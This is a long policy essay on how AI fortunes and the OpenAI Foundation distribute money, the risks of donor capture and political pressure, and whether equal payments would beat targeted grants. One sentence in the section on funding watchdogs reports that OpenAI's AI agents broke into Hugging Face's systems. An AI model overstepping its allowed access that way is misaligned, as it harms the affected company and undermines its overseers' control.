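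The reply also depends on how many independent donors a field has. AI safety has had two very large ones, Tallinn and Moskovitz, and they now share a process. SFF's list for 2026 contains about 115 grants. Tallinn's money is in all of them and Moskovitz's in about 70, so no organisation received money from Moskovitz alone. His arrival increased the total to $63.64 million, against an estimate of $14 million to $28 million, but seems to have added much less variety. The Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller fund that pools many people's donations, is closing and will send up to three-quarters of its remaining money mainly through a new platform that also uses the S-Process. Tallinn and Moskovitz are among that platform's donors.

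The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) deserves credit for looking outwards. Its 2026 grants include $295,000 to the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, and $142,000 to a European centre for civil society law. It also planned separate rounds on climate change and animal welfare, partly to reach organisations it had not funded before. Its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) recommends more grants than Tallinn was paying for, so that other donors could fund them. This helps the applicants, but if other donors follow the list, the same twelve people influence more of the funding.

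Both donors also have a stake in the industry. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and Moskovitz invested early too. Many of their grantees want to influence how governments regulate AI companies. Even so, the donors have funded opponents of the industry. The 2026 round gave about $1.5 million to PauseAI Global, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful systems.

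### What companies get for their donations

Companies have a more direct reason than individual donors to expect something in return. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) examines giving by 324 foundations attached to large American companies from 1998 to 2014. For each company and each member of the House of Representatives, it counts the issues the company lobbied on that the member's committees also handled. This count changes when members switch committees or companies take up new issues, so the study can compare one foundation's giving to one district over time. A company's permanent ties to a place, such as the town where it has its headquarters, would not affect the result.

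Corporate foundations gave more to charities in a Congress member's district when that member became more relevant to the company's lobbying. Donations from corporate political action committees (PACs), which pass employees' contributions to candidates, followed the same pattern. When a member left Congress, foundation giving to the district fell and later recovered. A nonprofit was also more than four times as likely to get a corporate grant if a member of Congress sat on its board, even after the researchers controlled for its size, state and field.

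Most corporate charitable giving is probably not political. Bertrand and colleagues estimated the share that is by assuming that all PAC giving is political. When the number of shared issues rose by 10%, PAC giving rose by about 6.4% and charitable giving by about 0.4%. Dividing the second increase by the first gives roughly 6.3%, the estimated share of charitable giving that is political. American companies gave $18 billion to charity in 2014, so the political portion would be about $1.13 billion, or 2.5 times what PACs gave to candidates in a year.

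This estimate is rough because it assumes that a committee seat makes PAC money and charity more useful to the company by the same proportion. If the seat did twice as much for PAC money as for charity, the political share of charity would be 12.6%. Another version of the calculation gave 15.9%. The total also assumes that the pattern found in foundations holds for gifts that companies make directly, which they don't have to disclose. The researchers suspect that a company with something to hide would prefer direct gifts, so the true share could well be higher.

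In their second study, *Hall of Mirrors*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021) tested whether grants affect what nonprofits tell the government. American agencies must publish most proposed regulations and consider the public's comments before making them final. The researchers matched comments from 2003 to 2016 with grants from corporate foundations, covering 892 companies and 11,002 nonprofits. A nonprofit was 76% more likely to comment on the same rule as a company if it had received a donation from that company's foundation in the previous year. The researchers compared the same company and nonprofit at different times, so a lasting shared interest in a subject cannot explain the increase.

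The comments also resembled each other more closely just after a donation. When a recent grantee had commented, the agency's explanation of the final rule was closer in wording to the company's own comment. These patterns don't prove that grantees change their positions to please donors. A company might instead pick a nonprofit that already agrees with it and pay for the staff time to write a comment. Bertrand and colleagues think this would require remarkably precise timing, but they can't rule it out.

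Regulators can be misled either way. They tend to trust a charity because it has no obvious financial interest, and they usually don't know who its donors are. The researchers cite a $1 million gift from the Coca-Cola Foundation to an association of children's dentists. The association had called soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay. Around the time of the gift, it began calling the evidence "unclear". In another case, a judge who struck down New York City's limit on large sugary drinks cited a legal brief from two nonprofits that had taken money from Coca-Cola and PepsiCo.

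An AI company that supplied a fund's money could gain influence in the same way, whether or not it sought any. A nonprofit that applies for a grant in March and comments on an AI safety rule in June has a reason to be tactful toward the company. Requiring grantees to name their large donors whenever they advise a government would cost little and would not stop anyone from speaking. The rule would work better if companies also had to disclose direct gifts.

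### Pressure from Washington

Private donors can offset a government's bias only if the government does not interfere with them. On 21 January 2025, President Trump told each federal agency to propose up to nine investigations of private-sector diversity programmes, and listed foundations with at least $500 million in assets among the possible targets. In May, the House passed a tax bill that would have raised the 1.39% tax on foundations' investment income to as much as 10% for the largest foundations. The Senate removed the increase before the bill became law.

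The tax would have fallen on large foundations of every political outlook, but other measures targeted particular donors. In August 2025 Trump called for racketeering charges against George Soros, whose Open Society Foundations fund many liberal causes. The New York Times reported the next month that a senior Justice Department official had asked prosecutors to plan investigations of Open Society. After a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk that September, Vice President JD Vance criticised Open Society and the Ford Foundation by name. Trump then signed a memorandum telling investigators to pursue people who finance political violence. Open Society said it opposed violence and funded lawful work.

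A government should investigate anyone who pays for violence, but it should start with evidence of a payment. These officials named the donors before showing any. They would also have to treat a conservative foundation the same way if its grantees had held similar protests.

Conservatives have made similar complaints about earlier governments. Under President Obama, tax officials singled out applications for tax-exempt status from groups with "Tea Party" or "Patriots" in their names and delayed them for closer review. The agency apologised in 2013. A later official inspection found that it had also searched for some left-wing terms, but the searches were a poor way to find rule-breakers in either case. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously allowed the National Rifle Association to sue a New York regulator, who had served under a Democratic governor and had allegedly pressed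 insurers to drop the group because of its views. The Court held that officials may criticise a group but may not threaten private companies into punishing its speech.

Court rulings don't help much when donors retreat before anyone brings a case. In 2025 the Gates Foundation stopped making grants through funds run by Arabella Advisors, a consultancy that managed several large progressive funds and that Republicans had attacked for years. The foundation called it a business decision, and it may have been one. But other foundations could still conclude that it was a response to political pressure, and a grantee who loses money this way has no official letter to use as evidence in court. A fund with tens of billions of AI dollars would be a much more tempting political target than most foundations, even if the government had no seat on its board.

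### MacKenzie Scott's approach

MacKenzie Scott, whose fortune comes from her Amazon shares, had given away more than $26 billion by the end of 2025. Her advisers usually research organisations quietly, without taking applications, and then offer a large gift that the recipient can spend on anything. Many recipients did not know she was considering them until she offered the money.

Unrestricted money removes one of a donor's main sources of influence. A charity that must report on a project every six months will shape the project to please the person reading the reports, but Scott asks for very little reporting. Most of her gifts have been one-off, so recipients have had less reason to court her, although she has since given some of them more. The Center for Effective Philanthropy, which surveyed hundreds of recipients over three years, found that most thought the gifts had made them financially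 stronger and that few had suffered when the money ran out. However, the center has received money from Scott, and the recipients had an incentive to sound grateful.

Scott gives up power over a gift once she has made it, but she and her advisers still choose the recipients in private. An organisation that never hears from her cannot tell whether she disliked its work or never knew about it. In 2023 she tried a different method, announcing an open call for community organisations with annual budgets of $1 million to $5 million. The nonprofit Lever for Change ran it, and 6,353 organisations applied.

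Applicants scored one another in the first stage. A panel of outside experts then reviewed up to 1,000 of the top scorers, and the finalists had their finances and records checked. Scott had planned 250 gifts of $1 million, but in March 2024 she announced 361 gifts totalling $640 million, with $2 million each for the 279 organisations the experts ranked highest and $1 million each for the other 82.

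Fellow applicants therefore made most of the rejections. They know the work well, but they are also competitors who might hope to gain by marking a rival down. With more than 6,000 applicants and only a few for each to score, doing so would barely have improved anyone's own chances. It would help much more in a contest with 20 applicants.

Peer scoring did not make the contest politically neutral. The contest was for groups that help people of modest means or people who face discrimination, and one of the criteria was a focus on equity. A church charity that helps poor families but dislikes the language of equity might have hesitated to apply. If it did not apply, it also had no part in the scoring, because the applicants were the judges.

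## How are the first AI fortunes being given away?

At the end of 2025, the OpenAI Foundation held assets worth more than six times what MacKenzie Scott had given away by then. Anthropic's founders have promised most of their shares to charity. Charities have received very little of this money so far, but the first grants and appointments give some idea of who will choose the recipients and how the money might affect groups that criticise AI companies.

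### A charity in charge of a company

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit and later created a company to attract investors. When it reorganised in October 2025, the nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation and received a 26% stake in the company. EconoTimes reports that the foundation's $167 billion of holdings consists of $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to shares, so its wealth depends almost entirely on one company.

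The OpenAI Foundation can appoint every director of the company and replace them at any time, according to Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026). Its 26% stake would not normally give a shareholder that power, but OpenAI's structure does. As of June 2026, the two boards had nearly the same members. Every foundation director except Zico Kolter also had a vote on the company's board, including Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. Kolter, a computer scientist, chairs the committee that reviews OpenAI's models and can delay their release.

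The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, approved the reorganisation on conditions. Delaware's attorney general required the foundation to keep its power over the company's board and told the company's directors to ignore shareholders' financial interests when deciding safety questions. Within a year, at least two foundation directors also had to have no seat on the company's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, may be the second. These conditions could matter a great deal for safety, but they do little to make the foundation give money away or treat applicants fairly.

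American tax law makes private foundations pay out about 5% of their assets each year. The OpenAI Foundation is exempt because, despite its name, it is legally a public charity, as the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) explains. Five percent of its holdings at the end of 2025 would have been about $8 billion. It gave about $41 million that year, roughly $1 for every $4,000 it held. The comparison is a little harsh, because the foundation had owned its new stake in OpenAI for only two months and could not easily sell shares in a private company. OpenAI filed confidentially to go public in June 2026. Once investors can trade the shares, the foundation will have much less reason to limit its giving.

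Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, a community grant-maker, contrasts OpenAI with the nonprofit health insurers that became for-profit companies in California in the 1990s. Those conversions put the insurers' charitable wealth into separate institutions with their own boards, such as the California Endowment. Orson Aguilar, a leader of Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 organisations, asked whether OpenAI's foundation was real or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". The coalition also wants the foundation to diversify its assets in case AI share prices collapse.

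Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, answers that the link is useful because the foundation will have more to give if the company does well. That is true, but the link also gives the foundation a reason to protect the share price. If delaying a model cut the price by 10%, the foundation would lose about $14 billion, more than 300 times what it gave away in 2025. Some observers compare the foundation to Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls a drug company and funds research with the income. Critics reply that the Danish foundation has an independent board and makes large, predictable grants every year.

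### What the foundation has funded

In 2024, the year before the reorganisation, OpenAI gave $7.5 million. Its plans have grown enormously since then.

| Purpose | Amount | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 208 community nonprofits | $40.5 million | Grants announced in December 2025 |
| Remainder of the first community fund | $9.5 million | Grants announced in June 2026 |
| 163 community nonprofits | $50 million | Grants announced in October 2026 |
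| Life sciences, especially Alzheimer's disease | $100 million | Plan announced in spring 2026 |
| "AI resilience", which includes model safety and biosecurity | Over $130 million | Staff were finalising grants in June 2026 |
| Jobs and the economy | $250 million | Initial commitment from spring 2026 |
| Curing diseases and AI resilience | $25 billion | Pledge with no published timetable |

Several of these sums overlap. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, Taylor promised at least $1 billion across all the foundation's programmes over the following year, and counted some of that towards the $25 billion. *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that by early December 2026 the foundation had approved $1 billion of commitments in eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars. The foundation has therefore roughly kept its promise, if approved commitments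 count towards it. But $1 billion is only about 0.6% of its holdings at the end of 2025.

The community grants, made through the People-First AI Fund, are the easiest to examine because the foundation has published the recipients' names. The October round equals about 5% of the $1 billion, and much larger sums will go to research and AI safety, where the foundation's choices could affect OpenAI's own business more.

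### Who chooses, and by what criteria

The foundation's board and a new staff decide on the grants. The board began looking for an executive director in March 2026 and had not named one by late June, so the programme heads reported to a board made up almost entirely of OpenAI's own directors. Two of the main programme heads also came from OpenAI. Wojciech Zaremba, who runs AI resilience, co-founded the company, and Anna Makanju, who helps nonprofits to use AI, was a vice president there. The exception is Jacob Trefethen, the head of life sciences, who came from Coefficient Giving, where he had overseen more than $500 million of science and health grants.

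Outsiders have had only a temporary role. In 2025 OpenAI set up a commission of nonprofit leaders, including the labour organiser Dolores Huerta, which recommended the community fund, more transparency and a clearer separation between charity and business. Its advice was not binding, and the commission disbanded after reporting. In January 2026 OpenAI did not answer the Chronicle of Philanthropy's questions about what formal system the foundation had for making grants.

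The community fund's published criteria are broad. The first round supported work such as civic engagement, AI literacy and job training. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) describes the second round, which was for community services, arts groups and local journalism. It went to nonprofits in 35 states and Washington, D.C. that are exploring how AI can help their communities, including a legal aid office testing AI for taking on new clients and a jazz workshop that wants to make its concert archive searchable.

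These criteria mildly favour applicants who are open to AI. The fund exists to explore what AI can do, so a theatre that wants to try AI for its accounts fits more easily than one that wants money to help its actors resist AI. The foundation says that it welcomes nonprofits that are only beginning to ask questions, and that grantees may choose to use no AI at all. Sceptics can therefore apply, but may feel some pressure to sound curious. This is documented screening through the fund's mission, though a private charity is entitled to do it.

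### What the grant terms protect

The community grants are unrestricted, so a recipient can spend the money on rent, salaries or a campaign for stricter AI laws. They are also "product-agnostic", meaning a grantee can use Anthropic's or Google's tools, or none. These terms remove two common ways for a corporate donor to benefit from a gift, directing the work and winning a customer.

The terms apply only after the foundation has chosen someone. They don't entitle a rejected applicant to an explanation, or oblige the foundation to renew a grant if the recipient later criticises OpenAI. Only a small number of recipients in the second round had returned from the first, and a group that knows renewal is unlikely has less reason to avoid criticising OpenAI. But the foundation has $25 billion more to give away, and a recipient could hope for a much larger grant from another programme.

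The grants averaged about $195,000 in the first round and about $307,000 in the second. A group with a budget of $600,000 would struggle to replace a gift of that size, while an organisation with a budget of $10 million would find it useful but not essential.

### Has the foundation excluded its critics?

The best-documented case suggests that the OpenAI Foundation's grants have not restricted recipients' advocacy. In its first round, the foundation gave $450,000, more than twice the average grant, to PICO California, a network of religious and community groups that belongs to the Eyes on OpenAI coalition. PICO's director, Joseph Tomás McKellar, told the Chronicle of Philanthropy that the application was fairly light, that the grant restricted PICO's advocacy no more than the ordinary rules for charities do, and that PICO would stay active in the coalition.

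One grant rules out a blanket ban on critics, but it is weak evidence of equal treatment. A company under attack has a good reason to be seen funding an opponent, and PICO was probably not the only coalition member to apply. A better test would compare the success rate of the coalition's members with that of similar nonprofits that had never criticised OpenAI. That would require the names of rejected applicants, which funders seldom publish. Nobody has produced a case in which the foundation rejected an applicant for their views, so such screening is only a suspicion.

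In 2025, OpenAI's lawyers subpoenaed several nonprofits that had opposed its reorganisation, including the San Francisco Foundation. They demanded internal messages about the groups' organising and funding, looking for links to Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who was suing it. OpenAI had some basis for asking, since a campaign secretly funded by a rival could have been relevant to the lawsuit. Encode, a small AI policy group that received a subpoena, had filed a legal brief supporting Musk. But Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, said the subpoena also covered the group's private messages about a California AI safety law, which had much less to do with Musk.

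Several of the nonprofits called the subpoenas intimidation, but nobody has proved that this was OpenAI's motive, and a subpoena is not a decision about a grant. Even so, a nonprofit deciding whether to criticise OpenAI now has to consider the cost of lawyers as well as the chance of losing funding. Robert Ross, who sat on OpenAI's commission and used to run the California Endowment, called the subpoenas "distressing". If they did discourage anyone from speaking or applying, the foundation's records could not show it.

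### Paying for the news

Local newspapers badly need money, and they also report on the AI industry. OpenAI supports them through both its company and its foundation, on different terms.

OpenAI's gifts often include credits to use its products. In 2023 it gave $5 million to start an AI studio at the American Journalism Project, a charity that supports nonprofit newsrooms, according to the charity's *The Product & AI Studio expands with renewed OpenAI support*. It added $5 million in cash and $3 million in credits in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026). Abu-Fadel's *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* (2026) reported that in September the company promised another $5 million in cash and $5 million in credits to newsroom fellowships run by the Lenfest Institute. Credits probably cost OpenAI less than their face value, and they encourage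 newsrooms to build their systems around its models.

The foundation's October round also included the American Journalism Project, so the charity receives both product credits from OpenAI and money from the foundation that isn't tied to any product. Its newsrooms may be allowed to spend that money on a rival's tools, but they already have OpenAI's at no charge.

Tom Rubin, OpenAI's chief of intellectual property and content, told Axios that the company supports local news because of its mission, and that the partnerships show how the technology can benefit society. OpenAI wants the public to believe this, and it has been fighting newspapers in court over whether it could train its models on their articles without paying.

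Richard Tofel used to run the business side of ProPublica, a nonprofit investigative newsroom. In *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI*, Tofel (2026) estimated that OpenAI had given American newsrooms $25 million in cash over a few years, far more than Microsoft or Google. He does not tell newsrooms to refuse the money. He has long opposed vetting donors for their politics, partly because readers could then doubt whether a newsroom would cover the rejected donors fairly. He would have accepted money from the conservative Koch family.

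Tofel thinks OpenAI gives money mainly as marketing, to spread its products and perhaps to soften demands for regulation and tax. By his account, the company spent about as much trying to influence one congressional primary in Manhattan as it gave newsrooms through Lenfest. He also warns against depending on the money, which he expects to stop at some point, as Facebook's did. He advises newsrooms to tell readers when an AI company has paid for a tool, even if the money came through another charity, and to spend more on investigating AI companies as they accept more of those companies' money.

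Tofel has a small stake because he has consulted for both Lenfest and the American Journalism Project, though that would give him a reason to be gentler. He warns about what could happen but doesn't name a newsroom that dropped a story. By contrast, Ben Werdmuller took part in the Lenfest programme as ProPublica's head of technology and says he never felt he had to abandon a careful approach. In *The Lenfest AI Collaborative has additional funding*, Werdmuller (2026) also describes himself as very far from an AI enthusiast. But ProPublica is a large, well-known newsroom with many donors, and a small newspaper might not feel as free.

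Critics of the AI industry also pay for coverage. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which places reporters in newsrooms, will provide $10 million for AI reporting by the end of 2027. Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, describes the center as close to the AI safety movement. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety grants, lists about $26 million in donations to the center, 89% from Coefficient Giving and 8% from Jaan Tallinn.

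The center says that a strict firewall separates its funding from its fellows' work, according to Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*. Newsrooms that take OpenAI's money could say the same, and readers should want the same evidence from both. Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donor, were early investors in Anthropic, so they also have a commercial interest. A reporter paid by Tarbell may be investigating OpenAI with money from investors in its competitor. There is no documented case of this interest changing an article, but readers would want to know about it.

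### Anthropic's founders and employees

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wrote in January 2026 that employees had also pledged shares worth billions of dollars and that the company would match them. Early employees could pledge up to half of their shares, and Anthropic would add three for each one. Someone with $10 million of shares who pledged half could therefore send $20 million to charity. Anthropic offered later employees a smaller match.

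If the founders together owned 10% of a company worth $1 trillion, a gift of 80% of their stake would be worth $80 billion, about half of what the OpenAI Foundation held at the end of 2025. But a public pledge is usually much weaker than the Windfall Clause's binding contract, because the founder can normally decide when to pay, whom to pay and whether to change the plan.

The money depends on the shares being easy to sell. Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both list, which he compares to the yearly spending of four or five Gates Foundations. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, notes that this is a projection from a model, not a commitment by donors. Berger has an interest in the subject, since Coefficient Giving advises wealthy donors.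 Even after a listing, insiders usually have to wait up to six months to sell.

Tofel worries less about this money than about corporate gifts, because it will come from many people with different motives. He has a good point, since a newsroom that offends one Anthropic engineer can ask another, while OpenAI's foundation has only one board to persuade. But the donors may be less varied than one would expect from such a large group. People who chose to work at the same AI company tend to share some beliefs about AI, many will take advice from the same few grant-makers, and all will be richer if Anthropic does well.

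Outsiders may also struggle to see where the money goes. If employees give through donor-advised funds, the funds' tax returns will not link individual employees to particular grants. If a group that campaigned against Anthropic lost several donors, outsiders could not easily tell whether the campaign was the reason.

### Who pays the watchdogs?

AI safety groups test models, investigate accidents and argue for laws that AI companies may dislike. They could come to depend on AI money directly, through grants from the companies they examine or those companies' foundations, or indirectly, through donors whose wealth is in AI shares.

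The OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme would make some independent testers directly dependent on the foundation for money. The programme is meant to support independent testing and stronger industry standards, and its $130 million would be a very large sum in a small field. Organisations that test OpenAI's models would be asking Zaremba, one of OpenAI's co-founders, for funding. He may be an excellent judge of that work, and he has publicly urged rival labs to test one another's models. But a harsh report on OpenAI could still embarrass his former colleagues and reduce the value of the foundation's assets. In late 2025, when OpenAI offered $2 million for research on AI's harms, some critics called it "grantwashing" and warned that it would give researchers conflicts of interest.

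Refusing such money also has drawbacks. Work on model safety is expensive, and few donors outside the industry understand it. A rule against all AI-derived money would probably force some of the best watchdog groups to close, since many of their donors made their fortunes in technology.

Redwood Research, an AI safety group, is an example of indirect dependence. After OpenAI's own AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of the outside investigators. Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, Stan reports, so it did not need OpenAI's approval to survive. But Stan worries that such scrutiny now depends on the value of AI companies. If a watchdog uncovered a scandal, AI share prices could fall, shrinking the donations that fund its next investigation. A general crash in AI shares would hurt most of the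 field's donors at once, so funding could fall even if no donor wanted to punish anyone.

Some critics of the AI industry have gained influence inside it. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. The foundation appointed him despite this view, or perhaps because of it. His appointment is good evidence that strong warnings about AI do not disqualify someone, but he works on the safety committee, and his appointment doesn't show how staff would treat a grant application from a group that wants to shut OpenAI down.

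Redwood's investigation was also an easier test of independence than an investigation of Anthropic would have been, because Redwood's main donor, Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic. Tallinn, another early investor, has helped to pay for PauseAI Global's campaign against the whole industry, so a stake in Anthropic does not always make a donor protective of the company. Moskovitz might also accept a harsh report on Anthropic, but Redwood could find out only by publishing one.

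## Should everyone get an equal share instead?

A fund that paid everyone the same amount would have no applicants to screen, so it would avoid most of the trouble that arts councils, research councils and private foundations have had. But each person would receive very little, so the case for equal payments depends on how much good a fund could do by choosing recipients and how badly it would choose them.

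### How thinly the money spreads

The Sanders bill would create a fund worth $7 trillion at current share prices, according to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a press release from the senator's office. His office calculates that paying out 5% a year would give everyone in America more than $1,000. The payments would be much smaller if the fund were smaller or the whole world shared it.

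| Source of the money | Amount for one year | People sharing it | Each person's share | Share if only the poorest tenth got it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the fund in the Sanders bill | $350 billion | About 343 million | About $1,000 | About $10,000 |
| 5% of the OpenAI Foundation's $167 billion | $8.35 billion | 8.3 billion | About $1 | About $10 |
| The Windfall Clause report's example donation for 2060 | $488 billion | 10 billion | About $49 | About $490 |

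The value of these sums depends on who receives them. A payment of $49 is about 16 days' income for someone who lives on $3 a day, but few Americans would notice it. A payment of $1 would be useless almost everywhere, because sending it could easily cost more than a dollar.

Even the American figure is optimistic. Munis (2026), in *'Make AI work for ordinary people'*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the most valuable companies the bill would cover, are not profitable. Companies without profits rarely pay dividends, so the fund might have to sell shares to raise the $350 billion, and sales on that scale would push down the price of the rest. Asked about this, Sanders said "We will see what happens" and that the public could not lose money on shares it had got for nothing. That is true of the fund, but a family relying on the payment could still lose it. If the fund spent only the 3%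 that Norway allows itself, each American would get about $610.

### A break-even rule

A simple calculation shows how captured a fund would have to be for equal payments to be the better choice. Its numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for an AI fund.

Suppose that a dollar paid out equally does 1 unit of good, that a dollar in a well-chosen grant does *m* units, and that a captured dollar does *h* units of harm. If a share *c* of the money ends up captured, then each dollar the fund gives out does, on average, (1 − *c*)*m* − *ch* units of good. Choosing beats equal payments when

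(1 − *c*)*m* − *ch* > 1

which rearranges to

*c* < (*m* − 1) / (*m* + *h*).

If *m* = 5 and *h* = 0, captured money is wasted, and choosing grants does more good than equal payments as long as the captured share is below 80%. If *h* = 5, a captured dollar does as much harm as a dollar of honest grants does good, and the limit falls to 40%. At exactly 40%, the honest grants do 0.6 × 5 = 3 units of good and the captured money does 0.4 × 5 = 2 units of harm, leaving 1 unit of good, the same as equal payments.

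| Good done by a well-chosen dollar (*m*) | Limit if captured money is wasted (*h* = 0) | Limit if *h* = 1 | Limit if *h* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 33% | 20% | 8% |
| 2 | 50% | 33% | 14% |
| 5 | 80% | 67% | 40% |
| 10 | 90% | 82% | 60% |

The limit is also the border between weak and strong capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, if the alternative to the fund is equal payments. The better a fund's grants are than cash, the more money it can lose to favoritism and still be worth having. If they are only slightly better, it can lose almost none.

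The rule leaves out several things that could change the answer, including who estimates *m*. That will usually be the fund's own staff, whose jobs depend on a high estimate. If they believe *m* is 5 and it is really 2, they will tolerate far too much capture.

A fund's *m* will also fall as the fund grows, because its staff will pay for the best projects first. They might find $8 billion of projects five times as good as cash, but they would struggle to find $488 billion of them every year. Instead of spending everything on grants, the fund could make them until the next one would do no more good than cash, then share out the rest equally.

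The rule does not count unfairness either. Suppose a panel funds superb research by one political side and rejects equally good work by the other. No money is wasted, so *c* is zero and the fund passes easily, even though it has screened out half of its applicants. For people who think a public fund must not do that, no value of *m* can outweigh this reason to prefer equal payments.

Finally, *h* can be negative, because a captured dollar may still do some good. If a corrupt official gives a grant to a cousin who needs the money about as much as anyone else, the dollar does 1 unit of good and *h* is −1. The limit then becomes 100%, so choosing does more good than equal shares whenever honest grants do even slightly more good than cash. Something close to this happened in Indonesia.

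### Finding the poor in Indonesia and Peru

The best evidence on choosing recipients versus paying everyone comes from aid to the poor. In *Universal Basic Incomes versus Targeted Transfers*, Hanna and Olken (2018) used household surveys from Indonesia and Peru to simulate both approaches.

Governments in such countries cannot look up who is poor. About 88% of working Indonesians and 79% of working Peruvians earn too little to pay income tax, so the state has no record of their incomes. Officials instead send people door to door to record what they can see, such as the roof, the floor and whether the family owns a refrigerator, and a formula uses these to predict the family's standard of living. Hanna and Olken built such a formula for each country from half of the surveyed households, then tested it on the other half, whose actual consumption they knew.

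The formulas made many mistakes. To reach 80% of the intended households, a government would also have to pay 22% to 31% of the others. Yet choosing recipients still did better than dividing the same budget equally among everyone. In Indonesia, the best result came from paying only about 19% of the population, which missed 58% of the intended households. In Peru, it came from paying 18% and missing 52%. The households that were paid received roughly five times as much as under an equal split, and most of them were very poor.

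This result depends on an assumption about how much more a dollar is worth to a poor family. In their main calculation, Hanna and Olken assume that a household with half the income of another values an extra dollar eight times as much. The conclusion stayed broadly the same when they assumed twice as much or 32 times as much.

They also weaken the popular argument that universal payments could save governments the cost of deciding who qualifies. The surveys and records cost only about 0.8% of the money paid out in Indonesia and 1.7% in Peru.

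Choosing recipients has some drawbacks that don't show up in the welfare totals. In Indonesia, with a mid-range cut-off, about 30% of households with nearly the same income were treated differently. Governments also keep the formula secret because families who know it can hide their possessions. In Colombia, reported scores began to bunch just below the cut-off as people learned how the formula worked. But secrecy means that a villager who gets nothing can't check whether the formula or a dishonest official was responsible.

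An experiment in Indonesia shows how much people can lose when they don't know what they are due. Every village head received a list of who could buy subsidised rice, and in some villages the government also posted a card to each eligible family. Families in those villages received 26% more subsidised rice, and the amount that went missing fell by between a third and 58%. If payments are equal and the government publishes the amount, everyone knows what they should get without a card.

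Hanna and Olken's findings apply much better to a global fund than to an American one. Where the tax office knows most people's incomes, a government can pay everyone and take the money back from the rich in higher taxes, so an equal payment works much like a targeted one. No tax office covers the whole world, so if a global fund paid everyone, the rich would keep their payments too.

Officials who test for poverty by checking a household's roof and refrigerator don't judge merit as a grant panel does, so they have few openings to reward an opinion. A fund could therefore choose people by poverty and keep most of the protection against viewpoint screening that equal payments offer, though it would need some defence against officials who cheat.

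### What village leaders took

In *Does Elite Capture Matter?* (2019), Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues measured that kind of cheating in 400 Indonesian villages. They surveyed 3,998 households, asked people to name the local leaders and their relatives, and checked whether leaders' families got more aid than equally poor neighbours.

Leaders with official posts did take advantage. They and their relatives were about 8 percentage points more likely than equally poor neighbours to have free health insurance, 5 points more likely to have received emergency cash and 3 points more likely to get subsidised rice. Informal leaders, such as teachers and religious figures, were 6 to 7 points less likely to get these benefits.

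Capture did little harm, because official leaders' families were only 9% better off than everyone else. They made up at most 15% of the population, and even in health insurance, where capture was worst, they were 8 percentage points more likely to benefit, compared with the average household's 42% chance. Multiplying 0.15 by 8/42 by 0.09 gives 0.003, so the average recipient was about 0.3% richer than the average recipient would have been without capture. Alatas and her colleagues estimate that ending capture would have increased the programmes' welfare gains by about 0.5%. Accurate poverty tests would have increased them by more than 20 times as much.

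They also ran an experiment with a new cash programme. In half the villages officials chose recipients by formula, and in the other half villagers ranked one another at a meeting, sometimes with only local leaders present. None of these methods gave leaders' families an advantage. The programme went to only about an eighth of households, and a village head can pass as middle-income much more easily than as one of the poorest people in the village.

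This evidence is reassuring about a fund that pays small, fixed sums to poor people. A cheat can claim only one health card, and the family that takes it is nearly as poor as the one that should have had it. The evidence offers very little reassurance about a fund that makes large grants. At 1MDB, the looted Malaysian state fund, a few people who were already among the richest in the country took billions of dollars. Whoever captured an AI fund would probably be more like them than like a village head.

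Equal payments would not stop every kind of cheating either. In an earlier version of the same paper, Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2013) found that official leaders got their extra share when benefits were handed out, not when lists were drawn up. A universal fund would have no list of the deserving to corrupt, but local officials could still keep some of the cash if the fund relied on them to deliver it.

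### Alaska pays everyone

Alaska has paid equal dividends from a windfall since 1982, and its politicians have argued about them for much of that time. In 1969, before money from a huge oil discovery began to arrive, the state's whole budget was $124 million. In fiscal year 1981, the state took in $3.7 billion from petroleum. Voters had amended the state constitution in 1976 to put at least 25% of mineral income into a Permanent Fund. Legislators can spend the fund's earnings but not the money saved in it.

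Alaska's first dividend plan was unequal. A 1980 law gave each adult $50 for every year they had lived in Alaska since statehood in 1959. A new arrival would get $50, and someone who had lived there the whole time would get $1,050. Ron and Patricia Zobel, who had moved to Alaska in 1978, sued.

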